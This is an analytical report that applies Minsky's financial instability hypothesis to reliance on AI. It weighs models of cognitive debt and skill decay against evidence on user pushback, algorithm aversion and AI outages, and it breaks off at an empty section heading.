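# Does Stability Breed Instability in Reliance on AI? The Objections and the Evidence

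## Minsky's hypothesis and how it is applied to AI

Hyman Minsky (1919–1996) was an American economist who held that long periods of financial stability lead people to take risks that end the stability. Most economists paid little attention to his "financial instability hypothesis" until the banking crisis that began in 2007, which commentators came to call a "Minsky moment". Some writers now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. They argue that the better an AI system works, the less its users check it and the fewer of them keep the means to work without it, so its eventual failure does more damage. Critics reply that AI fails often and visibly enough to keep people careful, that depending on a tool is unlike owing money, and that societies came to depend on electricity and computers without collapsing.

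The two sides disagree about the general claim that stability breeds instability, meaning that a calm period changes behaviour in ways that make a later crisis more likely or worse. Minsky developed this argument for borrowers and banks, and how far it applies to AI depends a good deal on exactly what he claimed.

### Three kinds of borrower

*The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) sorts borrowers by how much of their debt payments their income covers. A "hedge" borrower can pay both the interest and the principal (the sum borrowed) out of income. A "speculative" borrower can pay the interest but not the principal when it falls due, and so takes out a new loan to repay it. A "Ponzi" borrower cannot cover even the interest, and has to borrow more or sell assets to pay it.

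Suppose three firms each earn 100 a year after running costs and borrow at 5 per cent. The hedge firm has a long fixed-rate loan, and the other two have one-year loans.

| Firm | Debt | Interest due | Principal due | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 800 | 40 | 40 | Pays 80, keeps 20 |
| Speculative | 1,200 | 60 | 1,200 | Pays the interest, repays 40, borrows 1,160 |
| Ponzi | 2,400 | 120 | 2,400 | Puts its 100 towards the interest, borrows 2,420 |

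Now let the interest rate rise to 9 per cent. Nothing changes for the hedge firm. The speculative firm will owe about 104 in interest next year, which is more than it earns, so it has become a Ponzi firm although its business is exactly what it was. The Ponzi firm will owe about 218. Its lenders went along only because they expected its assets to sell for more later on. Minsky (1982), in *Can “It” Happen Again?*, a collection of his essays, gives the share purchases of the 1920s, which buyers made mostly with borrowed money, as a case of this kind. (The 1992 paper lists banks among the hedge borrowers. This looks like a slip, since a 1977 essay in the collection classes a bank with short-term deposits as speculative, and the 1992 definition points the same way.)

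Minsky's hypothesis is about drift from one of these classes to the next, and his 1977 essay described how it happens. Bankers and their clients leave a margin of safety when they agree on a loan, because they remember the last bad years. As good years accumulate, firms repay their debts without trouble, and the firms that borrowed most do best. In Minsky's words, "it paid to lever", that is, to use borrowed money to hold more assets than one's own funds would buy. The old margins begin to look wasteful, so both sides reduce them. The extra borrowing raises asset prices and investment, which seems to confirm their optimism. This can go on for years, but views about how much debt is acceptable can change very quickly once something goes wrong.

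The 1992 paper summarizes the theory in two "theorems". The first is that an economy can be stable or unstable depending on how its firms finance themselves. The second is that prolonged prosperity moves the economy from stable towards unstable financing. A crisis can start without a war, crop failure or other outside shock.

Minsky thought such crises could end without a depression. He credited government deficits and emergency lending by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, with containing the financial scares of 1966, 1970 and 1974–75. But he also thought rescues encouraged later crises, which is about the strongest form of the argument that stability breeds instability. *Minsky Crisis*, from the Levy Economics Institute, where he spent his last years, summarises the thesis this way: a cushioned crash rewards the people whose risk-taking caused it, another boom follows, and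 over time crises become more frequent and more severe.

### The volatility paradox

Minsky's bankers are, in a sense, fooled by good years. Brunnermeier and Sannikov (2014), in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, reached a related result in a mathematical model where nobody is fooled and everyone expects shocks. In the model, "experts" borrow from households to own machines and buildings, which they use more productively than households would. Experts keep some of their profits as a cushion against losses and pay out the rest.

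If shocks from outside the financial system become smaller, experts need less of a cushion, so they pay out more and let their leverage rise. A bad enough run of losses still exhausts the cushion, and then they must sell assets to households, who will pay less for them. Prices fall, the remaining cushions shrink, and the system generates turbulence of its own. This turbulence persists even as the outside risk goes away, which the economists call the volatility paradox.

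The paradox is easy to overstate. In the model's worked example, with outside risk at 10 per cent, the economy spends about 14 per cent of the time in crisis, meaning that less productive owners hold some of the assets. With outside risk at 1 per cent the figure is 3.4 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it is 3.1 per cent. The peak of the turbulence that the economy itself generates hardly changes, from 6.6 to 6.3 per cent. Calmer conditions therefore reduce the share of time spent in crisis, though only up to a point, and they do not reliably make crises rarer. As outside risk falls, the expected time before an economy in its normal state enters a crisis first lengthens and then shortens. At the lowest risk it is only about an eighth of what it was at 10 per cent. Experts in the model also borrow more when they can insure one another against their individual losses, which makes the system as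 a whole less stable.

Two features of the model matter for the comparison with AI. First, people can reduce their safety margins for good private reasons, without being complacent or forgetful, and still leave the system fragile. Second, a measure that makes each participant safer can make the group as a whole less safe.

### Does calm come before banking crises?

The model compares economies with more and less outside risk, but Minsky's claim was about one economy over time. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) tested that claim against historical data in *Learning from History*. They collected monthly share prices for 60 countries, covering 1800 to 2010 in the longest cases, and matched them with an existing list of banking crises, 259 of which fell within the sample. For each country and year, they measured volatility, the size of the swings in inflation-adjusted share returns, and compared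 it with the country's own trend, which they estimated only from data up to that year to avoid hindsight. They then checked whether volatility above or below trend over the previous five years helped predict the start of a crisis, after allowing for income per head, inflation, changes in public debt and the quality of political institutions.

After allowing for other factors, the researchers found that unusually low volatility helped predict banking crises, while the level of volatility itself did not. For each percentage point that volatility lay below its trend, the chance of a crisis starting rose by about one percentage point. That is a large effect, given that a typical developed country has had a banking crisis about once in 37 years, a chance of under 3 per cent a year. The effect was strongest when volatility was averaged over five years. It was about 0.6 points over one year and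 0.8 over ten, perhaps because people stop adding risk once calm seems normal. In shorter runs of data, beginning in the 1960s and 1980s, long calm also preceded unusually heavy lending and unusually high leverage among financial firms, as Minsky described. A country that had suffered a crisis in the previous five years was less likely to have another, which is consistent with lenders staying cautious for a while after a crisis.

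Danielsson and colleagues found no link between long calm and crises for 1800–1913, when few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships. The link also disappeared when they used a rival list of crises covering 24 developed countries from 1967 to 2006. The original list gave no link for those countries and years either, so the small sample is a more likely explanation than the choice of list. As with any study of this sort, something unmeasured could be causing both quiet markets and heavy lending. The data also record when crises began but not how much they cost, so we cannot tell from them whether calm does more harm than good overall. Still, the evidence that long calm raises the chance of a financial crisis is fairly good for the last hundred years or so.

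### From borrowing to reliance on AI

Minsky's name comes up in two easily confused debates about AI, one about finance and the other about reliance. In *Minsky's Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash*, the economist L. Randall Wray predicts a financial crash because AI companies have borrowed heavily against revenues that may never arrive, in some cases from lenders who also lend them the cash for their payments. His argument applies Minsky's theory to finance, its original subject, and does not depend on whether anyone has stopped checking what an AI system produces. The two arguments also start from nearly opposite premises, since Wray regards most of the claims made for AI as hype, while the argument about reliance begins with AI that works well. Either outcome could occur without the other. AI shares could collapse while the systems kept working, or users could forget how to work without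 AI while the shares held their value. The debates overlap in one respect, because a crash that bankrupted a provider could also cut off its users.

The other debate, which is the subject of this report, is about reliance, which means letting AI do a task instead of doing it oneself, or accepting its output without checking it. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) even applies Minsky's hedge, speculative and Ponzi labels to users of AI. The general argument has four steps.

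1. A spell without bad failures lowers the risk that people see in using AI.
2. People then check less, and they let their fallbacks lapse. A fallback is any person, skill, tool or procedure that can take over when the AI fails.
3. A hidden exposure builds up, because more and more work depends on AI that nobody could quickly replace or correct.
4. When a failure comes, it spreads from user to user or system to system and feeds on itself.

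With AI, the calm at the start of this chain may partly reflect failures that nobody noticed. A missed loan payment is hard to overlook, but a wrong AI output often looks right and sets off no warning. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes systems that are right often enough to earn trust, while their failures are plausible, intermittent and often unverified.

Fallbacks can also lapse without anyone being careless. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models workers who learn when the AI fails and lose skill over time. As the AI improves, it fails less often, but workers keep forgetting, so an employer has to set aside a growing share of cases for people to handle themselves to keep skill steady. This result depends on the assumption that people learn only from failures. If they also learn from checking correct output, they lose less skill.

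On the spread of failures, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, start from the premise that a financial system is safe when its members' troubles are mostly separate. Those troubles become less separate if many AI agents, which take actions as well as making predictions, run on one underlying model. The two Federal Reserve economists conclude that regulators must then look at the whole population of agents, because examining each firm's model separately will miss the common risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also predicts that similar systems will make correlated decisions, but points out that automation with spare capacity, varied suppliers and working fallbacks can make an economy more resilient. Whether failures spread therefore depends on how organisations set up their systems. A fault that hits a thousand firms in the same minute is a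 serious common-mode failure, but it feeds on itself only if the firms' responses make matters worse, for instance if they all switch to a rival service and overload it.

Each of the three objections applies to a different link in the chain. If AI fails often and visibly, perceived risk never falls very far (link one), and the later links do not follow. The objection that dependence is not leverage applies mainly to link four. A borrower in trouble has to sell, which lowers prices for everyone else, but a firm that loses its AI for a day may only work more slowly. Those who cite the precedent of electricity and computing accept that people gave up older methods and became dependent, but dispute that the exposure stays hidden and unprotected (link three). They argue that people notice what they depend on and build new safeguards around it, so an outage seldom grows into a general breakdown.

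### Three claims of different strength

Someone who says that reliable AI is dangerous may mean that failures become rarer but more damaging, that total expected harm rises, or that the system produces its own crisis. Each claim needs different evidence.

Suppose an office's AI makes ten bad errors a year, each causing 1 unit of harm. A better version makes only one a year, but that error causes 5 units of harm because the staff no longer catch errors early or know how to fix them. Total harm (the number of errors times the average harm of each) still falls from 10 to 5, and it would rise only if the one remaining error caused more than 10. The office is better off on average, but it might still have reason to worry, since an organisation that can absorb ten losses of 1 will not always survive a single loss of 5.

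The claim that the system produces its own crisis is about causes, and it could be true even while total harm was falling. On this view, calm itself makes the system so vulnerable that a fault a more watchful system would have withstood is enough to cause a breakdown. This claim depends on all four links. The claim that failures become more damaging requires much less, since it can hold for a single firm whose staff have lost a skill, without any contagion. An objection can therefore refute one claim without refuting another. If nothing in AI use resembles a forced sale, it is much harder to argue that the system produces its own crisis, but the office in the example is no safer.

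Minsky claimed that the financial system creates its own crises, and the study by Danielsson and colleagues lends this some support. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's worked example, the economy spends less of its time in crisis as outside risk falls, and the peak of turbulence barely changes, but at very low risk a crisis arrives sooner. Neither work shows that calm raises total harm, so making that claim about AI requires separate evidence of how often AI fails and how much harm those failures do.

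## The case that reliable AI makes reliance more dangerous

The worry that automation weakens the people who supervise it is decades older than today's AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where engineers had automated routine control and kept a human operator for emergencies. She pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Automation makes people worse at both tasks.

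Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An operator who has only watched for months may correct clumsily, making the process swing back and forth around its target, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings. An emergency also requires more skill than normal running, because something is already wrong. The operator has to act without the feel for the plant's current state that comes from running it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking control to get that feel.

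Watching is no easier, because experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep looking for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the event, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Bainbridge thought operators would not monitor a system effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

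She also pointed out that the people watching automated plants in 1983 had often run plants by hand, and that the next generation would not have. Supervision could therefore look sound for years while depending on skills that nobody was replacing. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the most spending on human training. She suggested remedies, such as a period of manual control in each shift or practice on simulators. She did not argue that automation increased the total harm from accidents.

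### Oversight needs practice

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use coding agents have to approve the agent's actions while it works, and as the requests keep coming, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Users also write less code themselves, and so lose some of the knowledge they would need to judge the agent's code.

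Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers train AI models partly on people's approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals will favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, and errors will become harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and have not observed it. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, arguing that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The distinction is fair, but their evidence of harm consists of users' own accounts and a study of brain activity during AI-assisted work, and neither measures how many errors people miss.

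The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (July 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI, and asks when the lawyer stops noticing important omissions. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a law that gives reviewers the power to step in cannot ensure that they recognise when to do so. Beginners may never acquire the skill, because the narrow, repetitive tasks that teach it are the most likely to go to AI first, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out. Some employees at the AI developer Anthropic already worry about losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code.

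However, an organisation can pay for practice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls for deliberate investment in training overseers, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests occasionally giving people work that the AI would otherwise have done. Anyone who thinks reliable AI is dangerous has to explain why organisations would stop paying for practice when the AI is doing well.

### Meng's model of cognitive debt

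Meng offers a mathematical explanation that is purely theoretical. The paper's charts come from simulations with chosen parameters, and it estimates nothing from data. It defines "cognitive debt", a phrase already in use, as the stock of AI-assisted work that a person could not reproduce, verify or correct alone.

Each person in the model has some skill, *k* (Meng's "cognitive capital"), and some debt, *b*. In every period the person chooses *a*, the share of demanding work to hand to the AI, and *x*, an amount of deliberate practice. Skill and debt then change as follows (equations 4 and 5 of the paper):

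- next period's skill = (1 − δ)*k* + ℓ(1 − *a*) + ν*x*
- next period's debt = (1 + *r*)*b* + *d*(*a*) − ρ*x*

People forget a fraction δ of their skill each period. They regain some through practice and some, ℓ(1 − *a*), through the work they still do themselves. Debt grows at a rate *r* even without further AI use, because gaps in the basics make later errors harder to detect. New reliance adds *d*(*a*) to the debt, and practice reduces it.

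In a normal period a person's output is skill multiplied by a factor that rises with AI use and AI quality. In a bad period, such as an outage or a confident error in a critical task, the factor shrinks and the person also loses an amount proportional to the debt. People therefore hand over less work when they think a bad period is likely. They form that opinion by a simple rule (equation 8):

- next period's perceived risk = (1 − λ) × perceived risk + λ × (1 after a crisis, 0 otherwise)

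The true probability of a crisis depends on Ω, the ratio of total debt to total skill, which nobody in the model can observe. The probability also rises with *M*, a measure of how far a few providers dominate the AI market. For calculations, Meng uses a form of equation 9 in which the probability is 1 − exp(−*c* × *M* × Ω^γ), where *c* and γ are constants.

Under Proposition 2, every period without a crisis lowers perceived risk, so people hand over more work. Debt rises relative to skill, and true risk rises with it. If the calm lasts long enough, perceived risk falls below true risk. Meng calls this a "cognitive Minsky moment", although "Minsky moment" usually refers to the crash rather than the build-up before it.

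According to Proposition 4, people might not become more careful after a crisis because they have output targets to meet. Suppose a worker must produce 100 and does so with a skill of 80 and an AI that multiplies it by 1.25. If the worker's skill falls to 75, the multiplier has to rise to 1.33, and the quickest way to raise it is to use more AI. Practice would restore the skill, but only later. The worker ends up using more AI than before the crisis if the extra output is worth more to them than the skill lost and the debt added. If practice also reduces the debt by less than the extra AI use increases it, the debt ratio climbs again, and each new crisis is at least as severe as the last.

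### A worked example

This example takes its starting perceived risk of 30 per cent from Meng's simulation, along with the debt ratios of 0.5 and 1.2 that separate hedge, speculative and Ponzi users. The other numbers are invented. The debt ratio rises evenly from 0.5 to 1.2 over 20 quiet periods, the learning rate λ is 0.1, and the crisis probability is 1 − exp(−0.1Ω).

| Quiet periods so far | Perceived risk | Debt ratio Ω | True risk |
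|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 0.50 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 17.7% | 0.68 | 6.5% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 0.85 | 8.1% |
| 12 | 8.5% | 0.92 | 8.8% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 1.20 | 11.3% |

At the start, people believe a crisis is about six times as likely as it really is, so their growing confidence brings them closer to the truth for the first eleven periods. They become too confident only from the twelfth period on. By the end, the true risk is about three times what they believe.

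A crisis at that point would raise perceived risk from 3.6 to 13.3 per cent, which is above the true figure. In this example, a single crisis is enough to end the complacency, and perceived risk would take about 12 more quiet periods to come back down. The argument that the danger persists through a crisis therefore has to rest on Proposition 4.

A calm this long is also unlikely. With true risk averaging about 8 per cent, the chance of 20 quiet periods in a row is only about 19 per cent. If the path of debt is held fixed, perceived risk after 20 periods averages 11.6 per cent across all possible histories, including those with crises, which is almost the same as the true risk. The wide gap in the table's last row therefore describes only the roughly one in five histories without a crisis. Meng's simulation assumes 80 periods without a crisis, which would have a probability below 2 per cent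 even if true risk stayed at 5 per cent. The proof that perceived risk must eventually fall below true risk even assumes that the calm continues for ever, while the probability of a crisis approaches certainty.

The story is more plausible if crises are rarer. If 0.01 replaces 0.1 in the formula and debt keeps growing at the same pace, perceived risk drops below true risk after 29 quiet periods. About three in four histories reach that point without a crisis, so complacency becomes the normal outcome. But true risk is then only 1.5 per cent, so these complacent people are still much safer than the worried ones in the table's first row, unless a crisis has become far more damaging.

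### What the model takes for granted

Users in the model learn only from crises. A quiet period calms someone who caught thirty small errors exactly as much as someone who caught none, though real users may well learn from small failures too. The model's users also don't consider how calm affects behaviour. A fully informed Bayesian, who knew how the whole system worked and updated correctly on the evidence, would realise that calm encourages borrowing and that debt was probably rising, and so need not become complacent. Meng concedes this and attributes the gap between perceived and true risk to the users' mistaken picture of the world, although the paper's introduction describes the same gap as a necessary consequence of "rational Bayesian updating".

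Meng also assumes that debt compounds faster than people forget, and this assumption drives the debt ratio upward. Whether lost skill behaves like money owed is a separate dispute. Meng says practice could stop the ratio from rising, but the proof of Proposition 2 leaves out the practice term *x*. In Equation 15 of the same paper, people practise until the burden of a little more equals its benefit, so they will do some practice unless the burden of even the first hour is too great.

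The omission can change the result. Suppose skill is 100, debt is 50, and unaided work exactly replaces the skill people forget. If debt grows by 10 per cent and new reliance adds 5, debt reaches 60 and the ratio of debt to skill rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Practice that reduced debt by 10 would have kept the ratio at 0.5, even if it taught nothing new.

The proof also misses an effect that works against its conclusion. AI multiplies skill in this model, so people with less skill gain less from AI and, by Proposition 1, use it less. If skill erodes during a calm, that should lower AI use even as growing confidence raises it. The simulation also violates the paper's requirement that β(1 + *r*) be below 1, where β is the weight people give to the next period relative to the present one. It sets β at 0.95 and *r* at 0.10, which gives 1.045, and above 1 the paper's formula for the cost of debt turns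 negative.

The biggest problem for the claim that *reliable* AI is dangerous is that AI quality does not appear in equation 9. There, better AI leads people to use more AI, which adds to their debt, but it does not directly make a crisis less likely. If an improved AI halved the coefficient in the worked example from 0.1 to 0.05, true risk at a debt ratio of 1.2 would be 5.8 per cent instead of 11.3, not much above the example's starting value of 4.9 per cent. AI quality in the model also falls as people use AI more, because AI-generated text contaminates the training data and fewer people catch mistakes, so the model describes a technology that deteriorates with use.

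Equation 9 also implies that a population without cognitive debt would never have a crisis, although Meng counts an AI outage as one. Users' loss of skill makes an outage more damaging, but it does not make data centres fail more often. The model includes the added damage as a loss proportional to debt, and this part of the argument holds even without the link between debt and the frequency of crises. The argument therefore gives weaker support to the claim that the system produces its own crises than to the claim that failures become more damaging.

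Proposition 4 has a similar gap. Under the belief rule, a crisis makes people more afraid of the next one, and by Proposition 1 this fear makes them use less AI. The proof omits this fear from its calculation of AI use after a crisis. Pressure to keep up output could still outweigh the fear, but it would have to be stronger than the stated condition suggests.

### The case without complacency

The argument does not depend on people misjudging the risk. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a manager who decides how much a worker uses AI and knows exactly how the worker's skill will decline. With parameters from one of the paper's charts, and an AI of middling usefulness that helps novices and experts equally, the manager's best choice is to use it for an eighth of the work. Output rises by 11 per cent at first, drops below its original level after about seven periods, and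 settles 1.6 per cent below that level. The manager still benefits overall, because early gains count for more than later losses. A worker who expects a longer career might disagree, and the paper uses the word "trap" only for cases where their interests diverge in this way.

More capable AI can make losses of skill and knowledge more likely. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, show that greater capability can widen the range of starting points from which people slide into low skill, because handing work over looks like the better choice for longer. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, find that if people cut back their own efforts sharply in response to AI advice, advice above a certain accuracy can eventually wipe out a society's general knowledge, and welfare is highest at an intermediate level of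 accuracy. Neither model covers what happens when an AI suddenly fails.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) probably makes the best version of the case, and it deals with failure directly. It compares organisations that are identical except for the quality of an automated checker that helps staff find errors. Each organisation foresees how its staff's skill will decay, bears the full cost of every missed error, and chooses the cheapest mix of practice, training and risk. The table shows the model's results after the checker has worked for a long time.

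| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Evidence has diminishing returns. When the checker already finds nearly every error, a little more human skill catches few additional ones, and the last hour of training is no longer worthwhile. So the organisation with the best checker lets its staff's skill decline, and when the checker fails, the staff do little better than people with no special training, who would catch about 13 per cent of errors.

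The organisation with the more reliable checker has not made a mistake by its own standards. Over a long period that includes interruptions, it misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the organisation with the weakest checker. During interruptions alone, it misses 41.3 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent. In this model, better AI therefore reduces the number of missed errors overall but makes interruptions much more dangerous. The numbers are illustrative and are based on the assumption that errors are no more frequent when the checker is down. If whatever disables the checker also introduces errors, the organisation needs a larger reserve of skill than the calculation indicates.

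The result also requires human skill and the checker to be substitutes. Some tools instead make an expert's judgement more valuable, as AI does in Meng's model, and improving them need not discourage training. Gan and Gan show that in their model skill and the checker are substitutes when the checker is good, but may not be when it is weak and the organisation tolerates very few false alarms.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) distinguishes an AI's capability, meaning how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, meaning how often it works. Greater reliability weakens a firm's reason to keep workers involved, since it will need them less often. It also gives workers fewer failures to learn from, and involvement can be highest when the AI is only moderately reliable. But workers who can change employers prefer jobs that build their skills, and if they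 care about this enough, competition for staff can lead firms to keep some of them more involved than the need for a fallback alone would justify. Greater capability strengthens this motive for keeping workers involved.

*The Institutional Window* gives a formula for the share of cases workers must work themselves to keep their skill constant, assuming they learn only from the AI's failures. The share is γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the rate of learning and γ the rate of forgetting. With equal rates of learning and forgetting, it is 91 per cent when the AI fails one time in ten and 99 per cent when it fails one time in a hundred. At those shares, the AI would be almost pointless. If workers also learn from correct output, the required share is lower, but it still rises with reliability unless a correct answer teaches as much as a failure does.

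Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the rarer an AI's errors become, the more an employer has to pay people to keep checking for them. A firm may then sensibly stop checking and accept an occasional failure, or even prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps staff alert. Checking costs less if it is predictable which tasks the AI does well and which it does badly, since people then know where to look.

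An organisation can prepare for the checker's failure by setting a minimum level of staff skill. In Gan and Gan's example, requiring staff to always be able to catch at least half of all errors without the checker adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers, but raises them by about 15 per cent with the best one. Staff must have the skill before the checker fails, because retraining takes time. If they lose a tenth of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, they need about 37 per cent more skill than the minimum when the checker fails.

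Some industries already have such rules. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep their licences active, and those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. These rules count hours and landings, so a pilot can meet them without much manual flying. The US aviation regulator encouraged manual flying in 2013, but in 2016 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did it.

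## The objection that AI fails too often and too visibly to breed complacency

Reactor operators and airline pilots need rules about practice because the emergencies they train for almost never happen. People who use AI at work see it fail often. A chatbot invents a reference, a coding agent breaks something that worked yesterday, or the service goes down for an afternoon, and anyone who uses these tools daily can probably name a recent case. A banker, by contrast, can go a whole career without seeing a banking crisis and sincerely come to believe that the old margins of safety were a waste of money. On this view, Minsky's argument fails at its first step, because someone who catches an AI in a mistake every week never has the long calm that the argument depends on, and perceived risk never falls very far.

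### Beliefs that respond to small failures

Users in Meng's model learn only from crises, but the belief rule needs just one change to let them learn from small failures too:

- next period's perceived risk = (1 − λ) × perceived risk + λ × (1 if the user noticed any failure, 0 otherwise)

Suppose the learning rate λ stays at 0.1 and the user notices one failure every five periods. A quiet period multiplies perceived risk by 0.9. A period with a failure does the same and then adds 0.1. If perceived risk is *H* just after one failure, it will be 0.9⁵*H* + 0.1 just after the next. The pattern repeats once these two values are equal, which gives *H* = 0.1/(1 − 0.9⁵), or about 0.24. Four quiet periods bring it down to about 0.16, and the next failure returns it to 0.24. Whatever the user believed at the start, perceived risk ends up moving between these two levels and never decays to zero.

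If the user in the earlier worked example had noticed a failure every five periods, they would never have become too confident. But this result depends heavily on how often failures occur.

| One noticed failure every | Perceived risk just after a failure | Perceived risk just before the next | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 24.4% | 16.0% | 20% |
| 10 periods | 15.4% | 5.9% | 10% |
| 20 periods | 11.4% | 1.5% | 5% |
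| 50 periods | 10.1% | 0.1% | 2% |

The average is the frequency of noticed failures. When failures are 50 periods apart, the user's situation is again close to Meng's original model, with long stretches of near-total confidence.

The rule also favours the objection, because it treats a misspelt name as raising perceived risk as much as a disaster does. If a small failure counts only a quarter as much as a crisis, perceived risk settles between 4 and 6 per cent, and true risk in the worked example rises above that range within five periods. People could reasonably discount small errors in this way, because a tool that often formats tables wrongly may be no more likely than any other to make a serious payroll error.

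Workers can also be wary of AI without being able to take over from it. The formula in *The Institutional Window* assumes that workers learn only from failures. Under that formula, workers who learn and forget at equal rates must still handle 83 per cent of cases themselves when the AI fails one time in five. Frequent failures could therefore keep people suspicious of AI output while they lose the skill to correct it.

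So the objection needs users to notice failures, blame them on the AI, remember them, and go on meeting them as the technology improves.

### Evidence that errors make people warier

The idea that people turn against software that makes mistakes is older than chatbots. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it "algorithm aversion". They found that people stopped using fairly simple algorithms after seeing them make even minor mistakes, and judged the algorithms more harshly than they would have judged a human adviser. The title of their paper calls this avoidance erroneous, so the problem was too little reliance. Other researchers have since found people favouring algorithms over human judgement, so aversion is not a general law.

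Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested the idea on generative AI. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the ten attempts failed. Participants guessed the outcome of each attempt before seeing it, and afterwards read a summary that included the error rate. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, so participants did best by bidding what they thought the chance was worth.

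Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. This decline is what the objection predicts, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference in bids ($0.23 against $0.25). That result counts slightly against the view that AI's more absurd mistakes will do the most to keep users careful.

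*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of almost 18,000 logged sessions in which open-source programmers used coding agents in their ordinary work. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, programmers pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The figure is 50 per cent if it includes the times they interrupted the agent as it worked. Pushback and interruptions both changed little between January and September 2026. Programmers kept only about two-thirds of the code that agents had left for them.

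This is the best evidence for the objection, because it shows people constantly pushing back on AI output during real work. But the 46 per cent includes more than AI failures, since Baumann and colleagues count a change of mind ("actually, let's do X instead") as pushback. They also used a small language model to label the prompts, and it agreed with human judges 79 per cent of the time on whether a prompt was pushback at all. The programmers had chosen to publish their session logs, and may be more attentive than most.

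Programmers complained as often as before but handed more of the work to the agent, which is harder to reconcile with the objection. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99 per cent of the code that programmers saved to their projects, known as "vibe coding", rose from under 20 per cent in February to over 50 per cent in recent months. Some of this rise may reflect new people joining, since the number of projects in the collection more than tripled after April. Vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, according to an automatic scanner, against 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, and a single scanner rule accounted for a third of all the weaknesses. Still, a programmer who repeatedly sends back a broken button can miss a security weakness in the code behind it.

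### Outages are hard to miss

Outages are hard to overlook, and they appear to have become more common. Ookla, the company behind the fault-reporting site Downdetector, counted what it calls high-signal disruption days for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, meaning days when a service drew more than ten times its own median number of user reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that the four services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

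Claude accounts for 39 of the 51 disruption days. Hardly anyone reported problems with it in early 2025, which lowers the median for the whole period, so an increase in users could have pushed many later days over the threshold without the service getting any worse. The other three services had 12 disruption days in total in early 2026, up from at most six a year earlier. ChatGPT had only two in early 2026, and its typical daily number of reports was lower in April 2026 than in April 2025. For most users of these three services, then, serious disruption happened a few times a quarter at most.

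Outages can also keep users from letting their fallbacks lapse, but they give users no particular reason to check answers more closely. An outage doesn't show whether the answers are right when the service is up. Someone who loses access to a chatbot twice in a month does have good reason to keep another way of doing the work. A second provider will not always be enough, since ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the morning of 3 September 2026, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual.

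Users may not hold the AI responsible for a failure. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) points out that a failed prompt or an endless login loop can look the same whether the fault lies with the AI provider, a cloud company or the network. A fault at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025 drew more than 315,000 reports in the United States. A user who learned that Amazon was to blame had no reason to think worse of the AI model. When the AI gives a bad answer, the user may suspect that a clearer prompt would have produced a better one. Many of the corrections programmers give coding agents supply information missing from the original request, and it is not obvious whom the programmer blames in those cases.

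### Failures that users do not notice

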